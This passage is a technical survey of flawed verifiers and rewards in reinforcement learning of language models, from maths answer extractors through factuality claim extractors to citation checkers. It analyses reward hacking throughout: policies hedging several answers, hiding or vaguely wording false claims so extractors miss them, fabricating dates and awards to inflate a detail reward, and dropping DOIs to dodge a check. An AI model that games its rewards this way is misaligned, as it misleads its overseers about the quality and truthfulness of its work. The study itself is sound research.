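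The audit also found a false positive. The checker with three kinds of comparison allows a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was at least 10,000, and none when it was smaller. This is a verifier error, since the wrong number did reach the comparison. It's hard to exploit because a policy must first come within 0.01% of the right answer.

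Gupta and Joshi cite another audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, and the share of right answers that were rejected can be much lower. If 80 of 100 responses are right and a checker rejects 14% of those along with all 20 wrong ones, about 11 of its 31 rejections, or 36%, are mistaken. The share of mistaken rejections depends heavily on how often the policy is right.

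Rejecting correct answers during training seems to lower the model's accuracy by a few points. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and the Hugging Face checker, which raised its average over six benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. When a small language model rechecked every rejected response, the average reached 57.3. A judge fine-tuned for the same job did worse because the policy learned to fool it. Gupta and Joshi report a similar difference from another study, in which correcting the false negatives raised the score from 51.82 to 54.46.

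GRPO may suffer more from these errors if they affect every correct response in a group, because the policy learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on eight responses to the same problem, although some of that correlation may reflect the problem's difficulty.

### The degree mark in Geometry3K

A checker that rejects one notation rewards the policy for using another. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) found that their own checker's normalisation step failed to remove a typeset degree mark, so it marked 62° wrong when the reference was 62. They had trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on 400 problems from Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, in five runs of 500 GRPO steps that differed only in random seed.

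Cakiroglu and colleagues corrected the checker and rescored 57,600 stored responses. The correction changed 237 verdicts, or 0.4%, all from wrong to right. But the faulty checker had supplied the training rewards for the five Geometry3K policies, so a right answer with the mark had received a lower reward than the same answer without it.

The policies may have learned to drop the degree mark. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that formatting can change during training and that the defect may then affect trained and untrained models differently, but they didn't measure this. The small number of changed verdicts could mean that the untrained model rarely wrote the mark or that the trained policies stopped writing it. The stored responses come in 15 sets of 3,840, three of them from the untrained model, so counting the degree marks in each set would probably show which explanation is right.

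Dropping the mark would be harmless in itself, because 62 is still the right answer, but it would inflate the measured gain, because the faulty checker would accept answers from the trained policy that it had previously rejected. By contrast, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a planted fault in which the checker accepted any negative number and the policy learned to add a minus sign, which changes the answer.

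### Three extractors as rewards

A small open experiment compared three extractors, first as measures of accuracy and then as rewards. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and prompted the model to put its final answer between tags. Each run used eight responses per problem and one random seed.

The *tag* extractor takes only what is between the tags. The *last-number* extractor takes the last number in the response. The *lenient* extractor gives credit if the reference number appears anywhere in the response, including the working.

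To see how faithful each extractor was, the experimenter had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identify the final answer in 500 responses. Its labels matched the experimenter's on 48 of 50 responses, and the experimenter was wrong on the other two. By the model's labels, 140 of the 500 responses were right. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that are accepted).

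| Extractor | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | F1 | Judged accuracy after training on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 5 of 140 | 57 of 360 | 0.813 | 0.460 |
| Last number | 12 of 140 | 5 of 360 | 0.938 | 0.320 |
| Tag | 96 of 140 | 2 of 360 | 0.473 | 0.480 |

The last-number extractor produced the worst model, even though its reward separates right from wrong answers best. Its $J$, calculated from the table, is 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the lenient extractor and 0.31 for the tag extractor. Training on the last number apparently made the model worse than the untrained model, whose judged accuracy was 0.460.

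This ranking is too uncertain to rely on. The final test had only 50 problems, and the last-number model got 16 right, compared with 23 for the untrained model and 24 for the tag model. Treating the results as independent samples gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points for each difference, so the gaps of 14 and 16 points could easily be chance. A second seed might also have produced a different order.

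The order also changes with the way the model generates text. The final test always took the most likely next token, whereas training samples tokens at random. In the sampled evaluations, scored by the last number, accuracy started at 0.265 and reached 0.325 with the last-number reward, 0.343 with the lenient one and 0.282 with the tag. The last-number run therefore improved when tested under conditions closer to training. (It had an advantage here, because its reward and its test used the same extractor.)

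The error counts for the extractors are more trustworthy, but they apply only to this model and prompt. The tag extractor, for example, missed many right answers because the untrained model often omitted the tags, and training can fix that quickly.

In the tag run, accuracy measured by the tag extractor rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of responses in the required format rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Dividing accuracy by that share shows that accuracy among formatted responses rose only from about 0.24 to 0.30. If accuracy among formatted responses had stayed at 0.24, better formatting alone would have raised the score to about 0.21, so roughly two thirds of the apparent gain came from formatting. This estimate is approximate because the responses that had tags before training may not have been typical.

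### When the format is the reward

The experimenter also ran a version that rewarded only the format. The share of correctly formatted responses rose from 0.438 to 1.000, and accuracy measured by the last number fell from 0.228 to 0.025. This run also used one seed, but the effect was large and accuracy stayed low at all five later evaluations, so chance is a much less likely explanation here than for the ranking of extractors.

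The experimenter suggests that once nearly every response earns the format reward, responses no longer differ in reward, so training does nothing to preserve accuracy. That can explain why accuracy didn't recover, but most of the fall happened earlier. Accuracy was already down to 0.060 after 20 steps, while the policy was still learning the format. Training had probably favored a way of producing the tags that came with bad answers. The prompt included an example with 42 between the tags, so even copying it would presumably have earned full reward.

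In another run, the reward gave a weight of 0.7 to correctness and 0.3 to format, and both improved. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and formatting from 0.390 to 0.838. When the lenient extractor supplied the whole reward, accuracy rose to 0.335 but formatting fell from 0.390 to 0.062. In a version of the model with 1.5 billion parameters, formatting rose from 0.230 to 0.398 under the lenient reward. Tags earned nothing in either lenient run, so the changes in formatting seem to be unpenalised drift in a direction that depends on the model.

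*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a format reward on a larger model and found the opposite effect on accuracy. Every response with at least one non-empty `\boxed{}` earned the reward, whatever was inside, so a policy could satisfy the rule by appending a box to anything it wrote. After 300 steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 13.8 percentage points from 49.4%. Training on correct reference answers raised it by 29.1 points.

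Some or all of this gain may come from how the researchers measured the untrained model's score. If that model solves a problem but writes the answer in a form the evaluation can't extract, teaching it to use a box raises its score without improving its mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most gave the untrained models much lower scores than official or standardised evaluations did. They argue that better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could have produced many of the gains without training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work by Shao and colleagues, adjusts the claimed gain from the box reward from 16.4 points to about zero. The 16.4 figure comes from another version of the results. Gupta and Joshi cite shifts of up to 10 points on MATH from answer extraction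 alone.

Shao and colleagues offer another explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its responses did so, and they were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. These figures reproduce the starting accuracy:

$$0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4$$

After training on uninformative rewards, the share of code responses rose to about 90% or more. If accuracy within each kind of response stayed the same, a 90% share would give an overall accuracy of 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. A 100% share would add 11.5 points, so the change in reasoning style could account for much of the 13.8-point gain, but not all of it.

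In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the growth of these habits to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. They say clipping can amplify behavior that was already common, even when the reward is random. The same uninformative rewards mostly failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families. Gupta and Joshi list the mechanism as still disputed.

The measurement and reasoning-style explanations can both be partly true. To separate them, researchers could score the same responses twice, once with the training extractor and once with a judge that accepts an answer in any form. A gain that appears only under the training extractor comes from formatting. The test should also use the prompt and sampling settings that suit the untrained model, because a judge can't recover an answer the model never reached before the token limit.

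### Several answers at once

A policy could also exploit extraction by offering more than one answer. Suppose one candidate has a 50% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. If the policy gives only the likelier one, its average reward is 0.5. If it mentions both and the extractor searches the whole response for the correct answer, its average reward is 0.8. A rule that takes only the last box removes this incentive, because a second box replaces the first.

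In the lenient run of the three-extractor experiment, the lenient score rose by 12 percentage points, from 0.377 to 0.498, but last-number accuracy rose by only 8. Responses that contained the right number without ending in it had therefore become more common. Such hedging would produce this pattern, but so would longer working or a closing sentence with another number in it. Someone would have to read the responses to tell which occurred.

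*SanSi* (2026) provides direct measurements, though for general question answering rather than mathematics. Its text generator was trained using rewards from a separate decision model, which could process its input in one loop or several. With the one-loop reward, the average answer grew from 2.6 to 5.5 words, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 32.5% to 9.6%. But a grader that judged meaning rather than wording marked 37.0% of answers correct before training and 37.5% after.

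Training with the eight-loop reward raised the share of answers that contained the reference answer plus extra words from 2.0% to 17.5%. For example, the model answered "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". The grader counted 95.6% of these longer answers as correct and 1.2% as hedged. Under every version of the reward, it classed at most 0.7% of all answers as hedged. The extra words were mostly a harmless change of format, caused partly by the reward treating an answer of two or more words as identical to the same answer with one word added.

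## Claim extraction in factuality training

Unlike a mathematics problem, a biography or an explanation has no single reference answer. The usual reward extracts a list of claims from the response and measures how many are true, as in the Marie Curie example, so a false claim missing from the list does not lower the reward.

### From a text to a score

FActScore, a measure from 2023, set the pattern that most later ones follow.

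1. A language model splits the text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program retrieves passages about each statement from Wikipedia.
3. A second model judges whether the passages support the statement.
4. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes how SAFE and VeriScore changed the extraction step used in FActScore, which works only for biographies. SAFE covers other subjects, rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's designers left out this relevance check because they argued that it removes too many checkable claims. VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, uses the neighbouring sentences as context, and checks each claim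 against web search results.

VeriScore rightly skips opinions and speculation, because nobody can check them against a source, but it may then miss a hedged falsehood like the one about penicillin.

### A reward built on VeriScore

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore into a training reward. The original program takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and got this below five seconds. If the extractor finds $T$ claims and the verifier supports $F$ of them, the reward is

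$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w.$$

The first term measures precision and the second rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one written by the policy before training, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The policy reasons before it answers, but the pipeline extracts claims only from the answer.

Suppose an answer contains six true claims and four false ones. The table shows the precision term for four things that could happen to two of the false claims.

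| The two false claims are | $F$ | $T$ | $F/(T+1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the answer and extracted | 6 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Deleted from the answer | 6 | 8 | 0.67 |
| In the answer but missed by the extractor | 6 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Replaced with true claims | 8 | 10 | 0.73 |

Deleting the claims and hiding them earn the same reward. The detail term is also the same, because $F$ is 6 in both cases. Replacing the claims with true ones earns more, so the incentive to hide claims applies mainly to facts the policy doesn't know. An answer that hides every claim gets nothing from the first two terms, because no claims are extracted.

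Only the third term depends on the whole answer. In the main model its weight $\mu$ is 0.1, which is less than the 0.12 the policy gains by hiding two claims. The judge also compares general quality, and Chen and colleagues themselves consider language-model judges unreliable on facts. A judge might well prefer a fuller answer that keeps its errors to one with the errors deleted, in which case hiding the errors would earn more reward than deleting them.

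The training method, a variant of GRPO, weakens this incentive somewhat because it subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one of four answers hides two false claims and the other three state them, the answer that hides them gets an advantage of +0.09, whereas standard GRPO would give it +1.73.

### What training changed

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the three terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

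| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

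Training on precision alone made the answers more accurate, but GPT-4o rated them worse. Adding the detail term strengthened both effects. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the policy was adding true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked the policy who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

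Here the verifier received all the facts about immigration law and correctly marked them true, but the reward didn't measure whether they answered the question. Adding the relevance term mostly fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

The difference between the second and third rows is harder to explain. With 30 supported claims out of 40, one more true claim adds about 0.0064 to the precision term but only 0.0003 to the detail term. A detail bonus that small shouldn't change the policy much. Each row seems to come from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

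The unsupported claims column matters most for judging whether the policy is hiding claims. Dividing the average counts gives a precision of 51.5% before training and 74.8% after training on precision alone. (These figures differ from the table's, which average the precision of individual answers.) If only the number of unsupported claims had changed, precision would have reached 69.9%, so the drop in unsupported claims accounts for about 18 of the 23 points. The extractor found around 12 fewer unsupported claims per answer after training. The counts would be the same whether the policy stopped writing these claims or wrote them in a form that the extractor misses.

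In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness when they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges general helpfulness, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The policy wrote irrelevant truths, as in the Wildes case, and trivially true, high-level statements. Replacing a specific false claim with a vague true one removes an error, but the reader learns less.

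Training isn't always the cause of irrelevant but true claims, however. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the recipe of Chen and colleagues with about a tenth of the training steps, and precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the resulting models answered that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Supported but off-topic claims appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that produced long answers, so the policy probably didn't learn this habit from the reward.

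### How much extractors miss

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) measures coverage directly by dividing sentences into *elements*, or separate pieces of information, and checking which ones appear in the extracted claims. For example, a sentence that calls the American flag iconic and says it has 50 stars and 13 stripes has three elements, of which only the two numbers are verifiable. An extractor that returns only "the flag has numerous stars and stripes" misses both numbers.

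They ran four extractors with GPT-4o on answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Claimify is their own method.

| Extractor | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore, which both teams used as a reward, missed 44% of the verifiable content and extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that human annotators considered factual. These figures may not carry over exactly to training, where other models did the extraction. They also depend on a language model's identification of the verifiable elements, although the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels when they reviewed 80 sentences.

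FActScore wasn't in this comparison, but *VeriFact* (2025) tested it against several other extractors. It missed relatively few facts but extracted more incomplete facts than VeriFact's own extractor did.

A policy can learn to exploit an extractor's missed claims only if the misses depend on how or where it writes a claim. There is some evidence that they do. *VeriFastScore* (2025) introduced a faster version of VeriScore, and its first author reviewed 21 responses by hand. The extractor missed claims in about 29% of them, and in half of those cases it took claims only from the last few sentences. An extractor that does this would be more likely to miss a false claim near the beginning of a response than one near the end, but the pattern appeared in only about three responses.

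Claimify discards any sentence with an ambiguity that the surrounding text doesn't resolve, such as an unclear "they", even if the rest of the sentence is clear. This affected 3.2% of sentences with GPT-4o and 5.4% with a Mistral model. The rule is sensible for fact-checking, because guessing at the meaning could produce a claim the writer never made. If it were part of a reward, however, a policy could keep a false claim from being checked by putting an ambiguous phrase in the same sentence.

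Extraction is also noisy. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored the same responses twice with VeriScore, fewer than half produced identical lists of claims. The extractor may therefore find a claim it missed on an earlier run, but a policy can still gain by making extraction less likely. An answer with six true claims and one false one scores 0.75 on the precision term if the extractor finds the false claim and 0.86 if it doesn't. Wording that lowers the chance of extracting the false claim from 90% to 50% raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.80.

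### Claims that change on the way

An extractor can also pass on a claim but change its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extractor returns only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find him opposing regulation of another industry, and the verifier will reject a true statement.

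Wrongly passing a claim because extraction removed its context matters more for training than wrongly rejecting one for the same reason. Metropolitansky and Larson rewrote each extracted claim with as much of its context as possible and verified both versions. Between 6.5% and 8.2% of claims, depending on the extractor and search engine, passed as extracted but failed with their context restored.

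Verification accuracy also depends on how finely the extractor splits a text. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that each verifier works best with a particular number of facts per claim. One verifier was most confident with two facts per claim, whereas FActScore aims for one. Lu and colleagues trained a small program to split claims to suit the verifier, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

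Splitting claims changes the precision term even if every verdict is right. In the answer with six true and four false claims, suppose the extractor splits each true claim in two and leaves the false ones whole. The term rises from 0.55 to 12/17, or 0.71, even though the extractor still lists every false claim. Something similar happens in practice. In one biography, VeriScore twice listed the statement that a woman was a community leader, with slightly different grammar, and counted both versions as supported.

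A bug in KnowRL, another factuality method, accidentally tested the effect of low coverage. KnowRL runs FActScore on the policy's reasoning when its answer is wrong. The code dropped the tag that opens the reasoning, which cut the average number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 and left two fifths of responses with none. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained the model with the bug and again after fixing it. Both versions learned to refuse almost every question, 96.8% with the bug and 98.3% without it. The refusals therefore had another cause, apparently the omission of an initial stage of supervised training. The comparison provides little evidence about whether models hide false claims from the extractor, because it measured refusals rather than false claims that escaped extraction.

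### Whether the missing claims were hidden

Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to extract claims during training. For the final evaluation, they switched to a smaller model that VeriScore's designers had trained to extract claims.

Tricks that work only on the Llama extractor can't explain most of the gain in precision. If they did, the second extractor would have found the claims hidden from the first, and most of the gain would have disappeared. With the second extractor, the main model's precision was still 23 points higher than before training.

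The two extractors could share a weakness. Both implement VeriScore and extract claims that fit its definition of verifiable, so both could miss a falsehood worded as speculation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human validation and that training may have adapted the policy to VeriScore's quirks.

The results of Chen, Asai and colleagues are somewhat stronger evidence against the model hiding false claims from the extractor. They trained with Qwen3-32B as the extractor but evaluated with GPT-4.1 and their own prompt, and the share of false claims still fell by 21 percentage points. These two extractors had less in common, so they were less likely to miss the same wordings, although they may still have missed some.

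Human audits of these measures usually check only claims that have already been extracted. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. This suggests that its precision scores are, if anything, too low for the claims it extracts. But all 300 claims came from the extractor's lists, so the audit couldn't find a false claim that the extractor had missed.

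No published study appears to have compared the number of false claims that the extractor misses before and after training. Such a study would also need the total number of false claims, because a model that learns to remove most of the errors the extractor catches would have a larger share of missed errors even if it made no new ones.

### A policy that fabricated in the open

One experiment on reward hacking used a biography reward with two easy places to hide false claims. The experiment prompted Qwen3-4B to write a one-paragraph biography of a named person. The pipeline kept only the text before the first blank line. An extractor then listed at most 20 claims, prioritizing the most specific ones, and a verifier checked them against the person's Wikipedia article.

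The reward had three main parts, each between 0 and 1. *Correctness* was the share of extracted claims that the article supported. *Detail* was the number of extracted claims divided by 15, capped at 1. *Quality* was a language model's rating. The experimenters also added a penalty for very simple prose after an earlier policy had started writing that way. They trained ten models with equal weights and ten with the weight on detail doubled.

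| | Before training | Equal weights | Detail doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With detail doubled, the policy filled its paragraph with exact dates, award years, institution names and lists of invented examples. A detail score of 0.96 means a typical biography had at least 14 extracted claims. On average, about one claim in nine was supported.

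The verifier received these claims and mostly judged them correctly. In a check of 139 claims from 25 biographies, people agreed with 88.5% of its verdicts. The fault was in the aggregation formula, which added more reward for an additional claim than it deducted if the claim was false.

Hiding false claims after the blank line would have been a poor strategy, because they could raise the reward if placed in the first paragraph. In a biography with five claims, one of them supported, adding a false claim to the first paragraph lowers correctness from 0.20 to 0.17 but raises the doubled detail term by 0.13, a net gain of 0.10. The same claim after the blank line would add nothing to the reward.

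Hiding a false claim would raise the score in a more accurate biography. If all five claims are true, a false sixth claim lowers correctness by 0.17 but adds only 0.13 for detail. Beyond 15 claims, detail is already at its maximum, so a false claim can only lower the score. The first case was rare, because fewer than a quarter of the policy's claims were correct at the start.

The runs with equal weights also show that training doesn't always find the highest reward. Their three reward components add up to 1.40, and the penalty for simple prose can only reduce that. The policies that fabricated claims averaged 1.46 when scored with the same weights. Fabrication would therefore have received a higher reward even without the doubled weight, but the policies in the equal-weight runs became more accurate instead.

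### Rewards without a claim list

Some rewards avoid the extraction problem by having the verifier check the whole answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied one such reward for answers based on supplied passages. The reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, so there is no extractor to miss a claim.

Training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO raised the reward from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of text copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. The answers also contained fewer of the expected facts. A penalty on copying made the policy decline to answer 64.5% of the questions.

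The policy had no way to hide a sentence, so it deleted sentences or copied safer ones. Deletion may also explain why there is so little sign of hiding in training with extractors. It gives the same precision as hiding, works with any extractor and needs no special wording. A policy already writes shorter answers sometimes, so training has plenty of them to reinforce.

Chen, Asai and colleagues developed a stricter reward, in which a language model compares the whole response with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. With this reward, 37.5% of the claims in long answers were false, compared with 40.6% for the policy trained on VeriScore, and the AlpacaEval score hardly changed. On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims the policy dropped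 were false.

This reward has its own gap, because it penalises only contradictions. A false claim passes if the retrieved documents don't mention its subject. The verifier receives the claim but lacks the evidence to reject it. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the policy also exploited the reward more crudely, by producing answers so short that they contained little to contradict.

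### Checking for facts that should be there

Another remedy is to decide in advance what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes KLCF, a method developed at Baidu. Before training, the base model answers each question, an extractor lists the claims in the answer, and a verifier compares them with Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question.

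During training, a language model compares each checklist item with the full response and labels it consistent, contradictory or missing. If $C$, $D$ and $M$ are the numbers of items with each label, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{C}{C+D+M}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

The checklist reward is one third recall plus two thirds precision. Missing items stay in the denominator of recall, so leaving out a known fact lowers the reward.

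The checklist is less effective against hidden errors. A response that gets six of ten items right, contradicts one and omits three receives a reward of 0.77. The reward rises to 0.87 if the policy deletes the contradiction or words it so vaguely that the judge marks the item as missing, and to 0.90 if the policy corrects the error. Like the formula of Chen and colleagues, the checklist therefore gives the highest reward for correcting an error, but the same reward for hiding it as for deleting it.

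The checklist also misses invented claims that contradict none of its facts. A made-up award, for example, affects neither recall nor precision. KLCF therefore adds a truthfulness reward, in which an extractor lists the claims in the response and a model trained on verified claims estimates the probability that each is true. Results for a 14-billion-parameter model show that the two rewards have opposing effects. The recall column measures how many supported claims, up to 32, appear in answers to a separate set of questions.

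| Reward | FActScore | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.661 |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.681 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the policy much more accurate but much less informative. Adding the checklist restored the lost detail and kept more than half of the accuracy gain, which is good evidence that a checklist discourages a policy from leaving out true facts. The combined reward still depends on the extractor to catch false claims outside the checklist, because the truthfulness score is an average over the claims the extractor finds.

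## Checks triggered by what the text shows: citations, detected errors, admitted shortcuts

Some rewards begin with a check that runs only when the response contains a particular visible feature, such as a reference list or an admission that the model took a shortcut. A policy can avoid the check by leaving that feature out, even if the response still has the fault the check would have found.

### A reward for references that exist

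Language models often cite papers that don't exist. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal used GRPO to discourage this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered medical questions and listed its references. This was a student project for CS224R, a Stanford reinforcement learning course, and it used one training seed and 40 test questions.

A program finds the reference list by its heading, "References" or "Bibliography", and checks each entry in one of two ways.

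- *If the entry has a DOI*, a permanent code for a publication, the program looks it up in the Crossref database. The reference is valid if the DOI belongs to a paper with the cited title and invalid if it belongs to a different paper.
- *If the entry has no DOI, or the lookup fails*, the program searches Crossref and another index, OpenAlex, for the title and authors.

The search gives each candidate paper a score:

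$$\text{score} = \frac{2t+a}{3} + y + 0.3j$$

Here $t$, $a$ and $j$ measure how closely the title, authors and journal match, from 0 to 100. The bonus $y$ is 40 if the year is right, 15 if it is one year off and 5 if it is two years off. The reference is valid if the best candidate scores at least 70 and its title similarity is above 70.

For an answer with $N$ references, the reward is

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1u,$$

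where $u$ is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1.

Goyal tested the model on four answers to each question, or 160 answers in total. The best results came after 750 training steps.

| | Before training | After 750 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward | −1.56 | −1.31 |
| References per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Invalid references | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Answers with only invalid references | 39% | 28% |
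| References with a DOI | 54% | 14% |

The number of valid references rose from 168 to 287, but invalid ones fell only from about 990 to 945. The average answer still contained 5.9 invalid references, down from 6.2 before training. The improvement was also partly temporary, since the invalid share had risen back to 79.7% by the end of training.

### Why the DOIs disappeared

The scoring rules may explain the missing DOIs, though Goyal interprets their absence as a sign that the policy learned to cite more carefully. A correct DOI earns no more than a successful title search, but a DOI that belongs to another paper makes the reference invalid even if the title search would have accepted it. Deleting the wrong DOI can therefore make an invalid reference valid with no other change.

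One answer about irritable bowel syndrome shows how this could happen. Before training, the model gave eight references, all with DOIs, and only two were valid. Four of the others failed because the DOI didn't match the title. One of those four was a 2011 gluten study by Biesiekierski and colleagues, who did publish a gluten trial that year, so the model may have remembered a real paper and invented its DOI. After training, the model dropped the DOIs, and five of its nine references were valid.

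The title search is also fairly lenient. A title similarity of 75 and the right year give a score of 50 + 40 = 90, which passes even if the authors and journal are completely wrong. Goyal tested the verifier on 47 references whose status was known. It accepted 35, all of them real, and wrongly rejected about 7.7% of the real ones, so only about nine of the 47 were fabricated. A verifier that accepts one fabricated reference in five would still reject all nine about 13% of the time.

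The number of references with a DOI fell by roughly 450, from about 625 to 170, while the number of valid references rose by 119. If about a quarter of the missing DOIs had been making acceptable references fail, dropping them would account for the whole increase.

Some evidence also suggests that recall improved. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89, and on a cancer question the policy began citing well-known immunotherapy trials. Models probably remember famous papers better because those papers appear more often in training data. But 21 extra mentions of one journal can explain only a small part of a gain of 119 valid references.

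Both explanations are probably partly right. Deleting the DOIs from the untrained model's references and scoring them again would be a simple test. If the number of valid references rose from 168 to nearly 287, most of the gain would come from the scoring rules. Goyal didn't report how many references passed by each route.

Dropping a DOI avoids the stricter check, but the verifier still searches for the reference's title. If a fabricated reference passes that search, the failure is a verifier error rather than an omission. Removing a false DOI spares readers a misleading link, but removing a correct one makes the paper harder to find.

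### Leaving out the reference list

A more serious gap in the reward is that an answer with no references gets −1, which is higher than the average reward at any stage of training. Ignoring the small penalty for uncited sentences, citing scores higher than omitting references only if more than a third of the references are valid. Because the program finds the reference list by its heading, an answer that put fabricated references under a different heading would presumably also get −1. GRPO would therefore favor it over answers that cited only fabricated papers and got −2.

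The policy didn't exploit this gap. The number of references the program found per answer rose slightly, which wouldn't have happened if many reference lists had disappeared or become unreadable.

Goyal also checked for other kinds of reward hacking and found no increase in repeated references or in references reused across questions. Before training, answers with a positive reward averaged only 2.5 references, which suggests that they scored well by citing little. After training, such answers averaged 7.5, about as many as other answers. Goyal treats this as strong evidence that the policy was not reward hacking, but it is less convincing than the other checks because only three answers (1.9%) had a positive reward before training and four (2.5%) after.

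The reward doesn't measure relevance, so a policy could score well by citing famous papers on the wrong subject. On a question about cannabidiol and liver enzymes, the trained policy cited well-known papers about anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. But the reward fell more on this question than on any other, so this isn't an example of a successful exploit.

### Correcting claims that a probe detects

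*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) introduces reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), a method that trains a model to correct its own false claims. The checks come from *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers work at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

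To train the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract about five million claims from answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT and check them with web search. They estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt.

The method has four stages.

1. *Locating claims.* The policy writes a long answer. One probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the previous token, which divides the text into short spans such as names, dates and numbers.
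2. *Classifying them.* Another probe estimates the probability that each span is false. Spans with a probability of at least 0.7 can go on to the next stage.
3. *Intervening.* The system shows the policy a flagged claim in a separate context. The policy chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short passage that does so. It makes 32 attempts for each claim, which form a group for comparison.
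4. *Rewarding the intervention.* One probe scores corrections and another scores retractions. The original model also checks whether the passage is readable and specific. An unreadable attempt gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0.

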